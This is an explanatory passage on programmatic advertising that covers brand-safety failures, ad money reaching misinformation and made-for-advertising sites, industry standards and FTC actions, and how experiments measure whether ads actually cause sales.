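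Human buyers used to vet newspapers and television programmes before placing ads in them. In Stanford HAI's *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that advertisers now get plenty of information about the people who see their ads but little about what is on the sites where those ads appear.

### The YouTube withdrawals of 2017

In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for companies and charities, including Mercedes-Benz, Waitrose and Marie Curie, were running on YouTube videos by supporters of Islamic State and the neo-Nazi group Combat 18. People who post videos can earn a share of the ad money, so the advertisers were probably paying some of these supporters. YouTube is a closed platform and no outside exchange was involved, but Google's software matched ads to viewers much as an exchange does.

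In March the British government and the Guardian suspended their YouTube advertising, and the agency group Havas withdrew its British clients' ads. AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed in the United States within days.

Google promised stricter default settings, more controls for advertisers and more staff to review content. In April it stopped placing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It also said that people would check every video in Google Preferred, its package of the most popular channels. Human review thus returned for the most expensive ad space, where ad prices could cover its cost.

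Some advertisers returned within months, while Procter & Gamble stayed away for about a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later reported that YouTube's ad revenue rose from about $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018, so any lasting loss was small compared with the platform's growth.

### How software judges a page

The simplest rule is a keyword list, which stops the DSP from bidding if the page's address or text contains a listed word. A list is cheap and easy to understand, but it matches words regardless of their meaning, so "shooting" can rule out both a report of a massacre and an article about a photo shoot. In early 2020, many advertisers blocked the word "coronavirus" while newspapers were publishing many articles about the pandemic. Newsworks, the marketing body for British newspapers, warned that its members could lose £50 million in three months.

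Verification companies also sell classification models, which analyze pages in advance and give each one a risk level for categories such as violence, adult content and hate speech. The advertiser chooses the levels it will accept, and the pre-bid filter rejects all other pages.

In 2024, the Adalytics report *“AI” brand safety technology* examined how well such technology worked on Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans of games, films and television. A multinational company had asked for the review. Its agency, DSP and verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe, and it was paying for keyword blocking and for checks before and after the bid. Adalytics found the company's ads on obscene pages.

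Adalytics then found ads for Procter & Gamble, Microsoft, Disney, the US Navy and dozens of other organisations on pages with titles such as "Decapitation" and "Zoophilia." An Ikea ad ran on a page whose title called for the lynching of Black people, and text inside the ad seemed to list a charge for DoubleVerify's brand safety service. A Grammarly ad with a similar reference to IAS ran on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times.

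Fandom's pages also queried an IAS tool for publishers, which returned a risk level in seven categories before any auction began. Adalytics compared the tool's ratings of Fandom pages with its ratings of ordinary news and lifestyle sites.

| Page | Risk level from IAS's publisher tool |
|---|---|
| Fandom article titled "Child pornography" | Very low in all seven categories |
| Fandom article whose title is a racial slur in ornamental letters | Very low in all seven categories |
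| CNN article about a Blue Origin space capsule | High for adult content |
| Reuters article about an Apple antitrust case | Medium for hate speech |
| Washington Post article about a senator's inquiry into workplace injuries | Medium for violence |
| Article about pumpkin spice lattes in The Manual, a lifestyle magazine | Medium for alcohol |

The ornamental letters may explain one of the misses, because a computer stores them as different characters from ordinary letters, but they can't explain the miss on the page called "Child pornography." The tool also had each page's full address, because Fandom's pages sent it. It rated at least one sexually explicit article as high risk, so it wasn't giving the whole site one label.

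These examples show that the tool could be badly wrong in both directions, but not how often it was. Adalytics searched for offensive pages and did not estimate how many ads ran on them. It had to infer the category names from abbreviations such as "vio." As in its later study of bots, the ratings came from the publisher tool, not the advertisers' filter. Some of the pages were encyclopedia-style articles that certain advertisers might accept. The text inside the ads about charges is better evidence that some advertisers were paying for protection on the pages where their ads appeared.

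When a filter wrongly rejects a news article, the newspaper loses a sale and the shoe company buys an impression elsewhere, but when it wrongly accepts an obscene page, the shoe company takes the blame. Advertisers therefore have good reason to block too much, even if newspapers earn less from reporting on wars and crime as a result.

To correct a rule, an advertiser also needs to know which pages its ads ran on. One marketer at a Fortune 500 company told Adalytics that none of the platforms the company used offered reports by page as standard, so it couldn't work out its exposure.

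### The image host

Classification is harder when a page has almost no words. ImgBB, for example, lets anyone upload pictures for free and is funded by ads. In early 2025, Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* reported that ads from major companies had run on the site, which had been known since at least 2021 to host some child sexual abuse material. Companies involved in selling or delivering the site's ads included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Criteo. In Adalytics' sample, Google's exchange, its publisher ad server and its DSP DV360 did not appear to be trading on the site by January 2025.

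An Adalytics researcher found the material by accident and reported it to law enforcement. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed receiving several reports and issued takedown notices for two items it judged to be abuse material, according to Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers* (2025).

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Amazon, Google, DoubleVerify, IAS and the two bodies that certify verification companies, the Media Rating Council and the Trustworthy Accountability Group. In their letter to Google, quoted by Digiday, the senators said that ad networks that place ads on such sites had "in effect created a funding stream" for the crime. They asked IAS how many pages it had reported to the American centre for missing and exploited children since 2021, and how much it had earned from ads on sites known to host the material, according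 to the text published by Blackburn's office.

DoubleVerify replied that its customers had bought very few impressions on the site and that most of those ads had appeared beside neutral content (quoted in AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*). In its *Statement on Adalytics Report*, the company added that its blocking had stopped tens of thousands of ads on the site in the previous 30 days, and that it had now blocked the site for its customers while it investigated. So some customers' settings had kept their ads off the site while other customers were still buying there. The company later promised to give advertisers page-level reports (Campaign Asia's *DoubleVerify to add URL-level reporting amid CASM controversy*).

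DoubleVerify's point about neutral content may well be true, since the site had many ordinary users. But an ad beside somebody's holiday photograph still helps pay for the servers that store the harmful content, and a filter that checks pages one at a time doesn't prevent that.

### Funding misinformation

The same problem arises with websites that publish false news. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, combined lists of misinformation sites with records of who advertised where from 2019 to 2021. The lists came from earlier research and two organisations that rate news sites, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. The data covered 42,595 advertisers and 5,485 websites, 1,276 of which were on the lists.

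Nearly three-quarters of the misinformation sites carried ads. Among the American sites NewsGuard had rated, 2.7% of the misinformation sites had a paywall, compared with 25% of the others. Advertising is therefore probably the misinformation sites' main source of income.

To find out whether automated buying made a difference, Ahmad and colleagues looked week by week at the 100 most active advertisers in each year. In an average week, 79.8% of the advertisers that used digital advertising platforms, which distribute ads across many sites automatically, appeared on at least one misinformation site, compared with 7.7% of those that did not use such platforms that week.

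The study was observational, and companies that use the platforms may also buy more ads. The association remained after adjusting for industry and changes over time. The 79.8% also counts a company with one ad on a misinformation site the same as a company with a million. The advertisers in ISBA's British audit each reached about 40,000 sites in under three months, and ads spread that widely are likely to land on a few bad sites. The result shows that automated buyers rarely avoid these sites completely, but not how much they spend there.

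The researchers then surveyed 442 managers and executives, recruited through two universities' executive education programmes. On average they guessed that 44.5% of companies using ad platforms appeared on misinformation sites, far below the 79.8% in the data. Only 20% thought their own company's ads had appeared there recently. Most asked the researchers to check, and among those whose companies were in the data, about 81% had appeared on such sites. When the researchers told them, 62% of those who replied to the follow-up said they were surprised. People who asked for a check may have had more reason to worry than those who didn't, but the gap between 20% and 81% is too wide for that alone to explain.

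### Does it hurt the advertiser?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested customers' reactions. They offered 4,039 Americans a $25 gift card from a company of their choice, told some of them that the company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation websites, and then let everyone choose again. About 4% of the people who weren't told this switched to another company's card. Learning about the ads raised that share by 13 percentage points. The increase was still 10 points when the researchers also explained that ad platforms played a large part in placing the ads.

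Those who switched because of the information gave up about $9.85 of the card's value, judging by how they had rated the cards beforehand. Regular customers were less likely to switch.

The experiment measured what people do when somebody tells them about a company's ads, but few customers are ever told. If a newspaper story reached 1% of customers and they reacted like the people in the experiment, the company would lose about 0.13% of those purchases. The Times caused so much trouble for YouTube's advertisers in 2017 because it told many people at once.

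The topic of an ordinary news article seems to matter much less to the ads beside it. In 2024 the agency group Stagwell surveyed nearly 50,000 American adults and reported that ads performed about as well beside articles on politics, crime or inflation as beside sport and entertainment. Stagwell had an interest in this result because it was encouraging advertisers to return to news sites. The survey is still a good reason to doubt keyword lists that keep ads off the news, but it does not show that advertisers are unharmed when their ads appear on the worst pages, since a sober article about a murder is very different from a page calling for lynchings.

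The ANA found that bad placements are rare for the advertisers it measures. In its benchmark for the third quarter of 2025, 99.1% of spending went to what the ANA called low-risk environments. Its announcement does not define "low-risk," but the ANA describes the measure as AI-powered, so the figure depends on software that classifies pages, as the IAS ratings did. If the software mistakes an obscene page for a safe one, spending on that page counts towards the 99.1%. The sample was also favourable, because these advertisers placed 81.6% of their spending through private marketplaces.

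Even if the 99.1% figure is exactly right, the remaining 0.9% of a $1 million campaign is $9,000, which buys about two million impressions at $4.42 CPM. Many of those may be only mildly risky, but one screenshot is enough for a newspaper story, so a company can have an excellent average and still be embarrassed.

### GARM and the X lawsuit

After 2017 the industry tried to agree on common rules. American agencies set up the Advertiser Protection Bureau through their trade association in 2018, and the World Federation of Advertisers followed in 2019 with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). GARM published a "brand safety floor," a list of content that should carry no ads. Eleven of the 12 categories in its 2022 version, such as terrorism and illegal drugs, closely matched a standard IAB Tech Lab list, and the twelfth was misinformation.

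A common floor spares each advertiser from writing its own rules and gives platforms one standard to meet. It also means that a publisher that falls below the floor can lose many advertisers at once. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers, accusing them of using GARM to organise a boycott after Musk bought the platform. The federation closed GARM within days. Years earlier, advertisers had left YouTube together without facing a similar suit.

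X claimed that the boycotting advertisers had withheld billions of dollars. The advertisers answered that each had made its own decision, and that Musk had dismissed the staff who kept the site suitable for family brands. On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in Dallas and barred X from filing it again (Scarcella, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She ruled that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers, even if it had lost revenue or cut its prices (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). She did not decide whether the advertisers had acted together.

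X has appealed. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that Boyle was wrong to require the boycott to involve X's competitors, because buyers who negotiate jointly harm the seller directly. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* supports neither side. The institute thinks X described a suitable injury, but that Boyle should have asked separately whether the alleged boycott harmed competition, and it takes no position on whether it did.

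### The FTC's conditions on agencies

The FTC, which used settlements, had more success than X. In September 2025 it approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a rival agency group, IPG, on the condition that Omnicom not withhold ads from publishers over their political views unless a client individually told it to (FTC (2025)). Public Knowledge objected in *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the order ignored the merger's more likely effects on competition.

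In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that the agencies had agreed on one brand safety standard through GARM and the Advertiser Protection Bureau instead of competing to offer better tools, and that this harmed their clients and conservative publishers. The complaint quotes an agency executive who described GARM as a place for "check[ing] their competitive relationships at the door." All three companies settled at once, so no court tested the allegations. Havas, which had led the withdrawal from YouTube, settled on 30 June (MLex's *Havas settles with US FTC over 'brand safety' standards* (2026)). Judges have approved all four settlements.

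The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP for ten years from steering clients' money with lists based on political views, another organisation's standards for journalism, or commitments to diversity. WPP can use such a list if a client expressly asks for one, but it can't offer that client's list to anybody else. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. The order does not protect fraudulent content or require WPP to drop a supplier, such as a DSP, for blocking sites under the supplier's own policies.

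Ahmad and colleagues had proposed the opposite default, in which companies would use lists from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index to keep their ads off misinformation sites. An American advertiser can still do this, but it now has to raise the matter with its agency itself, and four out of five executives in the survey did not believe their own company's ads had appeared on such sites.

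## Why did websites built only to carry ads attract so much money?

The ad industry calls a website "made for advertising," or MFA, if it pays a few cents for each visitor and fills its pages with ads. Such a site might publish a slideshow of the world's highest-paid golfers with five ads on every slide. The slideshow passes the checks for harmful content and for bots because it is inoffensive and real people click through it, but it can still be a poor place to advertise.

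### Who decides which sites count

In September 2023 the ANA and three other trade bodies defined "made for advertising" websites by five features, listed in *Leading Trade Groups Define “Made For Advertising” Websites* (ANA, 2023). Ads take up at least twice the usual share of the page, which on a desktop computer means 30% or more. Ad spaces quickly reload with new ads, or a slideshow makes the visitor click through many pages of them. Most visitors arrive through paid links. The articles are generic and often old or copied. The design usually comes from a template. A site needs only "some combination" of these features, and the announcement does not specify how many.

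The trade bodies deliberately left the definition of "made for advertising" (MFA) open to interpretation so that each buyer could decide how much paid traffic to tolerate, according to Digiday's *MFA should stand for made for arbitrage*. In practice, private firms apply the label. The research firms Jounce Media and DeepSee.io use their own methods, which Digiday says focus largely on arbitrage, where a site buys visitors cheaply and sells their attention for more. DoubleVerify sorts sites into tiers and lets the advertiser choose what to avoid. AdExchanger's *Inside The Secret Meetings To Define MFA* reported that some publishers feel buyers have unfairly grouped them with MFA sites.

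The advertising industry does not classify these sites as fraudulent, according to *Advertising trade groups release new parameters for spammy made for advertising sites*, an article on the website of the American advertising agencies' association.

### How a site profits from bought visitors

The site's main expense is its visitors. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner pays 5 cents for each person who clicks a content-recommendation link, one of the paid headlines at the bottom of many news articles. The visitor looks at 10 pages with 8 ads each, advertisers pay $2 CPM, and the owner keeps 65% after fees:

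10 × 8 = 80 impressions,

80 ÷ 1,000 × $2 = 16 cents,

16 cents × 0.65 = 10.4 cents.

The owner makes 5.4 cents before the cost of running the site. If the visitor left after one page, the owner would take in about 1 cent and lose 4. At these prices a visitor has to load 39 ads to cover the cost of the click, which is why such sites split short articles into dozens of slides.

Jounce found that many of these sites remove ads when somebody types in the address, but fill the page with them for people who come through social media, search engines or recommendation links, according to the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023). An agency employee who looks up a suspicious site may therefore see a page with few ads.

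### Why the bidding software bought them

A DSP optimizes for the goals its users set, and many users chose goals that these sites met easily. In a 2023 survey of ANA members who manage advertising, respondents rated brand safety, viewability and invalid traffic as the most important measures of a programmatic campaign, followed by reach and CPM. All five ranked above return on ad spend.

Made-for-advertising sites had good viewability, few bots and mostly harmless content, and their impressions cost 25% less than impressions on other sites. More of their video ads played to the end, often because they started automatically with the sound off.

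Suppose the shoe company's agency asks for viewable impressions at the lowest price. A newspaper charges a $2.67 CPM and 70% of its ads are viewable, so a thousand viewable impressions cost $3.81. A slideshow site charges a $2 CPM and 80% of its ads are viewable, so a thousand cost $2.50. The DSP will direct more of the budget to the slideshow site, and the agency's report will show a lower cost per viewable impression.

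The price of these ads looks low because it is quoted per thousand impressions (CPM), not per thousand people reached. *Does Forbes operate "made for advertising" pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* describes a visit that Adalytics recorded in 2024 to a 52-slide slideshow on a Forbes site. One person was shown at least 201 ads, including 27 for New York Times subscriptions. Those 27 ads cost the Times about 6 cents, which works out to $2.24 per thousand impressions but $60.39 per thousand people reached.

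Viewability has a similar weakness, because an ad can count as viewable without anyone looking at it. Five ads around one photograph can all count as viewable while the visitor looks only at the photograph, and when an ad space reloads, the new ad can count too.

Much of the money probably came from campaigns that aimed for low prices and viewable impressions, because a DSP set to find the cheapest credited sales should have avoided these sites. Jounce estimated that their ads were at least 50% less likely than the internet average to get credit for a sale, even though many advertisers credit the last ad a customer encountered before buying, which might be expected to favor sites that show 80 ads per visit. If the ads cost only 25% less than average, each credited sale cost at least 1.5 times as much.

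### Do the ads sell anything?

Jounce's estimate is weak evidence about whether the ads caused sales, because it counts credit instead of comparing people who got the ads with similar people who didn't. It may also be partly circular, because Jounce defines these sites as ones that achieve "superficial KPIs like viewability" (KPIs are performance targets) by annoying their visitors, so a site whose ads sold well might escape the label. In AdMonsters' *Ad Tech Industry Experts Weigh In On the MFA Scourge*, a director at IAS said that his company's findings agreed with Jounce's but gave no figures.

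General Motors ran a more direct test, though it wasn't limited to these sites. In 2018 it found that its ads had run on more than 800,000 websites and other online properties. It then tried limiting campaigns to lists of 15,000 and 4,000 properties, and neither limit hurt its performance measures, ANA reports. The dropped properties had apparently contributed little, but most of them had also shown very few of the ads, since 99% of impressions had come from only 28,000 properties.

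The ANA accepts that some marketers, particularly those seeking an immediate response, may find value in made-for-advertising sites.

### How much money went there

Among the 21 advertisers in the ANA's 2023 study, websites built only to carry ads received 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. Those shares imply a discount of about a third, somewhat more than the 25% the ANA reports. Every advertiser bought space on these sites, with the share of spending ranging from 0.13% to 42%. The ANA identified the sites using a DeepSee list of 4,500, about 2,200 of which had carried the advertisers' ads. The 500 largest received 98% of the money spent on these sites.

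Private marketplaces gave buyers less protection than they might have expected.

| Type of sale | Average CPM | Share of impressions on MFA sites |
|---|---|---|
| Private deal covering 1–10 websites | $6.03 | 0.02% |
| Private deal covering 11–500 websites | $8.49 | 1.3% |
| Private deal covering more than 500 websites | $5.52 | 19.8% |
| Open auction | $2.75 | 26.8% |

In the largest private deals, advertisers paid twice the open-auction price for a similar mix of sites. Tom Triscari, an adviser to the ANA, compared these packages of ad space to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The seller mixes cheap space with good space to keep the average price down, and the buyer judges the package by its reputation.

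The supply of ad space on these sites had grown quickly. Jounce put their share of open-web auctions (not sales) at about 5% in 2020, 15% in 2021, 20% in 2022 and 30% by mid-2023, according to AdExchanger's *Why MFA Is Ad Tech’s Biggest Problem*.

### The hidden Forbes site

The slideshow that Adalytics recorded was on www3.forbes.com, a second version of the Forbes website. More than 70% of its visitors came from paid links, while over 90% of the main site's visitors came through search or directly. Forbes kept the second site's pages out of search results and redirected anyone who typed in the second site's home address to the main site. According to a Wall Street Journal passage in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), one 700-word article became 34 slides, which showed a reader on a computer about 150 ads instead of around seven. At the prices in the earlier example, seven ads would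 earn less than a cent and 150 would earn 19.5 cents.

Buyers often didn't know where their ads were going. Four exchanges sent bid requests that labeled some of the hidden site's ad space as belonging to the ordinary Forbes site, and Adalytics confirmed that ads had run on the hidden site for buyers who had blocked it. The crowded slideshow was legal, but some experts call this kind of mislabeling domain spoofing. Forbes blamed Media.net, which managed its bidding software, and Media.net said the error was unintentional, according to TheWrap's *Forbes Caught Stuffing Digital Ads Meant for Dot-Com on Clickbait ‘Ghost’ Site*.

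Forbes closed the site in April 2024. It called the Journal's story "deeply misleading" and said the site had only about 1% of Forbes's users. But five advertisers told the Journal that between 10% and 28% of the impressions they had bought on Forbes.com since 2022 had run there. Early checks by agencies found lower shares, up to 4% or 5% per client, according to Digiday's *More distrust in the marketplace*.

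Forbes and the five advertisers could both be right. If one reader in 100 is shown 150 ads and the other 99 are shown seven each, that one reader accounts for 150 of 843 impressions, or 18%.

### The crackdown

Before the ANA published its first findings in June 2023, only about 46% of the media staff it surveyed knew about made-for-advertising sites, and 8% of companies tracked their spending on them. Agencies and software firms soon announced they were blocking the sites. Omnicom's media chief said in December 2023 that the sites were "being weeded out." Yet in *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads on “Made for Arbitrage” websites in 2024?*, Adalytics found Tropicana ads on such a site, with a label showing that an Omnicom agency had placed them.

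Exchanges had a financial reason to remove these sites slowly. Chris Kane, Jounce's founder, said in AdExchanger's *MFA Might Finally Be On Its Way Out* that any exchange banning them two or three years earlier would have taken a "huge revenue hit." Equativ, an SSP, removed them from its private deals in 2023 but kept selling their space in open auctions until 2025. By then, according to Equativ's Curt Larson, the sites' share of publisher revenue had fallen from 20–30% to 0–2%.

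Kane attributes the decline to thin profit margins. In the earlier example, the owner's profit disappears if the average price falls from $2 to 96 cents. Every buyer who blocks the site reduces the competition that holds the price up.

Smaller advertisers had less help avoiding these sites. Most blocking tools charge a fee per thousand impressions that midsize advertisers usually can't afford, and few DSPs block the sites by default, Kane said in AdExchanger's *Jounce Partners With Self-Serve Buying Platform AdLib To Block MFA By Default*. His firm sells its own list of sites to block.

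### Is the fall real?

The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that these sites received 0.4–0.6% of spending throughout 2025 and 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The share rose to 1.3% in the second quarter and fell to 0.4% in the third, according to Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 15% from 2023, which covered websites only. The newer figures include connected TV, which made up 47.5% of spending in early 2026. The ANA treats connected TV as having no made-for-advertising activity, so excluding it raises the 1.1% to about 2.1%, and the latest 0.4% to about 0.7%. The benchmark also subtracts fees and other losses in sequence, so a non-viewable ad on a made-for-advertising site probably counts only as non-viewable.

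The advertisers that volunteered for the benchmark may also be unusually careful, and its first edition, in 2024, covered only 11 companies. But the advertisers in the 2023 study were volunteers too, and 15% of their spending went to these sites. Together with Equativ's figures from the selling side, this suggests that the share big advertisers spend on these sites has probably fallen a lot.

Labels are a harder problem. An owner can move to a new address or remove just enough ads to avoid a list, and the ANA would then count the spending as good. An average can also hide heavy buyers. In the second quarter of 2025 the median advertiser spent 0.8% on these sites, while some spent up to 28.7%, according to ANA (2025). (That median is hard to square with the 0.4–0.6% the ANA later gave for the year.)

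The trend outside the benchmark is uncertain. *AI is scaling a billion-dollar fraud problem, and you’re the victim* (Tison, 2026) cites data in which placements on these sites rose 14-fold in a year, but gives no starting number. Tison does public relations for Spider Labs, a fraud-protection vendor.

### Pages written by AI

The ANA named "AI slop" as a growing type of made-for-advertising site when it reported the rise in early 2026, but it did not measure how much of the rise AI had caused. The number of companies supplying data had also nearly doubled that quarter, which could have raised the average by itself.

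The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026) defines AI slop as low-value content that AI mass-produces to earn ad money, with little or no human input. With the ANA and Fiducia, it estimated that such pages took 1.3% to 2.4% of open-web spending in a sample worth $14.84 million. The lower figure comes from more than 30,000 page evaluations in which people verified the suspicious cases, and the higher one from classifying whole sites. By one count, reported in EMarketer's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising and ad quality* (2026), 88% of AI slop also qualified as made for advertising.

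AI slop scored better on the usual checks than the ordinary pages it imitates. Invalid traffic made up 0.05% of its total, compared with 0.32% on ordinary pages, and 77.2% of its ads were viewable, compared with 74.9%. Low prices could warn a careful buyer about the older sites, but not about AI slop, where a thousand impressions that met the ANA's quality criteria cost $7.08, compared with $6.15 on ordinary pages.

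These sites may also be more profitable. Many have poor content and too many ads but do not rely on paid visitors, according to AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop To Blame?* (2026). If the visitor in the earlier example had come free from a search engine, the owner would keep all 10.4 cents, and even a single page of eight ads would make money.

AdExchanger's *AI Slop Sites Are On The Rise* reports that DecryptAds, which investigates advertising supply chains, found more than 2,100 AI-generated recipe sites carrying ads from Fortune 500 companies. The sites' "about" pages featured invented cooks, one of them shown in an altered photograph of the actress Emily Blunt. DecryptAds used ads.txt and sellers.json files to work out who was selling the ad space. Many exchanges are still deciding whether to sell that space.

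## Do automatically bought ads cause sales?

Even if the shoe company has kept its ads away from bots, obscene pages and slideshow sites, it still doesn't know whether the ads sold any shoes. The agency's report lists sales to people who had earlier seen or clicked an ad. The company needs to know how many of those people would not have bought the shoes without the ad. The industry calls these extra sales the ad's incrementality.

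### Why the usual reports cannot say

Attribution is the practice of crediting sales to ads. The common last-click rule credits a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, if the click came within a set period before the sale, often seven days. Looser rules also credit ads that the buyer only saw. These rules cover only people who bought something, so they can't show whether those people would have bought it without the ad.

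Suppose the shoe company shows one ad to each person in two groups of a million. One group recently left shoes in the company's online basket, and the other has never visited its shop. Each sale is worth $40, and the software credits every sale to the ad.

| | Left shoes in the basket | Never visited the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ads at $4 CPM | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Buyers if there had been no ad | 2,000 | 50 |
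| Buyers with the ad | 2,050 | 200 |
| Sales in the report | 2,050 | 200 |
| Sales the ad caused | 50 | 150 |
| Reported cost per sale | $1.95 | $20.00 |
| Cost per sale the ad caused | $80.00 | $26.67 |

Ads shown to the basket group cost $4,000 and brought in $2,000 of extra sales, while the same spending on newcomers brought in $6,000 of extra sales. But a sale seems ten times cheaper in the basket group, so anybody who reads the report will move money there.

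Bidding software makes this mistake automatically, because a DSP values an impression by the reader's chance of buying. It would value the ad at $82 CPM for a person with shoes in the basket and $8 CPM for a newcomer, when the extra sales make the ads worth only $2 and $6 CPM. A DSP that targets likely buyers will spend much of its budget on people who would have bought anyway. To bid correctly, it would have to predict how much the ad changes a reader's chance of buying, but nobody can observe the same reader both with and without the ad. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) describes how one such platform measured the effect of whole campaigns, but leaves pricing single bids by the ad's effect to future work.

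Even slight targeting can hide the effect of an ad. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that brings $30 in profit per sale. The ad pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. The paper claims that if the targeted people are 10% more likely to buy even without the ad, this difference is 600 times the ad's effect. That is right only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which is too large a difference to fit the "very modest" targeting the paper describes. If 2% of ordinary people and 2.2% of the targeted people would buy without the ad, the difference is 12 times the ad's effect, and an analyst who ignored it would still greatly overestimate that effect.

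Attribution can also miss sales that an ad caused. If someone sees the shoe ad on a phone and buys the shoes in a shop a month later, the sale won't appear in a last-click report.

### How to find out what would have happened

Advertisers can correct for this by withholding the ad from a randomly chosen group of people, called the holdout or control group. This group contains about the same share of people with shoes in their baskets as the rest of the audience, so a large enough difference in purchases can be attributed to the ad. The difference is usually expressed as a percentage of the control group's purchases, called the lift. The ad in the table had a lift of 2.5% among people with shoes in their baskets and 300% among newcomers.

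Many people in the test group never see the ad. They may not visit a page with space for it, or a rival may outbid the shoe company. An analyst can still make a fair comparison by including everybody in both groups, whether or not they saw the ad, a method known as intent-to-treat. Comparing only those who saw the ad with the whole control group would be misleading, since people who see more ads spend more time online and differ in other ways. Intent-to-treat avoids this problem, but it dilutes the ad's effect by counting people who never saw it. If one person in ten sees the ad, ten extra sales per thousand viewers become one extra sale per thousand people in the test group.

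Another method is to show the control group unrelated ads. *Effects of Internet Display Advertising in the Purchase Funnel* (Hoban and Bucklin, 2015) studied a seller of financial tools that showed its own ads to one random group of browsers and charity ads to the other. This identifies who in the control group would have seen the seller's ad, but someone has to pay for the charity ads. The ad platform's software may also pick different readers for a charity than for a bank.

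Ghost ads avoid both problems. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) describes a version that Google uses. Google's software randomly assigns each browser to the test or control group. When a browser opens a page with an ad space, the software runs a practice auction that includes the shoe ad, whichever group the browser is in. If the shoe ad wins, the software records a ghost ad. It then runs the real auction, leaving out the shoe ad if the browser is in the control group. The analyst compares people in the two groups who have a ghost ad on record. The control group's ad spaces go to other paying advertisers, so the shoe company doesn't have to buy filler. In 95% of the paper's experiments, the results did not differ significantly from the intent-to-treat comparison.

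An advertiser can also switch off its ads in randomly chosen regions and compare total sales there with sales elsewhere. The advertiser doesn't need to track individuals or rely on the ad platform's records, and it can count purchases in shops. The drawback is that a country has only a few hundred regions, and local weather or a rival's sale can affect all the customers in a region.

### Why a clear answer costs so much

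Even a fair experiment can fail to give a useful answer, because ads are cheap and purchases vary a lot. Lewis and Rao examined 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, most with hundreds of thousands to millions of participants. The firms spent $2.8 million on the ads, which ran on Yahoo's sites. Both researchers had worked at Yahoo.

Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If half the price of each product is profit, the ads must raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even, and by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. People in the sample spent $7 on average during the campaign, but most spent nothing and a few spent hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation was $75.

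With *N* people in each group, the standard error of the difference in average sales, which measures how far it may be off by chance, is

$75 × √(2 ÷ *N*).

With a million people in each group, the standard error is about 11 cents. An effect of 35 cents is more than three times as large, so the company can be fairly sure that the ads increased sales. But it can't tell whether they paid for themselves, because only 7 cents separate a 25% return from breaking even. To make 7 cents three times the standard error, the company would need about 20.7 million people in each group and would have to spend about $2.9 million on ads for the test group alone.

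Few advertisers can run experiments that large. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median one would have needed nine times as many people to do so. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from zero. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median 95% confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company might learn only that its return was between a 40% loss and a 60% gain.

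Lewis and Rao warn that these results, which come from large, established companies, may not apply to small firms or new products, where a few extra sales stand out more. The experiments date from 2007 to 2011. Ghost ads and larger platforms have since made tests more precise, but *Inferno* (Johnson, 2023), a guide to such experiments, still calls the effects of display ads "tiny."

Measuring the effect of ads without an experiment is also difficult. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, the ads accounted for about five millionths of the variation in what people spent, so an analyst who compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't has to remove every other difference between them almost perfectly. In 2008, the president of comScore, a measurement company, called such a comparison "straightforward" and reported a 300% improvement among people who had seen ads. Lewis and Rao point out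 that if this were true, advertising prices should be at least ten times higher.

### Search ads: eBay switches them off

The best-known experiment concerns search ads. In 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on searches for the word "eBay" on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, but kept them running on Google for comparison. The free search results, where eBay's site was usually near the top, replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. People who search for a shop by name generally already intend to visit it.

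eBay then tested its other search ads, which appeared for words such as "shoes." It switched them off on Google for about 60 days in a randomly chosen 30% of American television regions. Sales there fell by less than 1%. By the company's usual methods of estimation, the return on these ads had looked like more than 1,600%. The experiment put it at −63%, which means eBay lost 63 cents of each dollar it spent. The confidence interval ran from −124% to −3%, so the evidence that the ads lost money was only just conclusive, but it was more than strong enough to rule out 1,600%.

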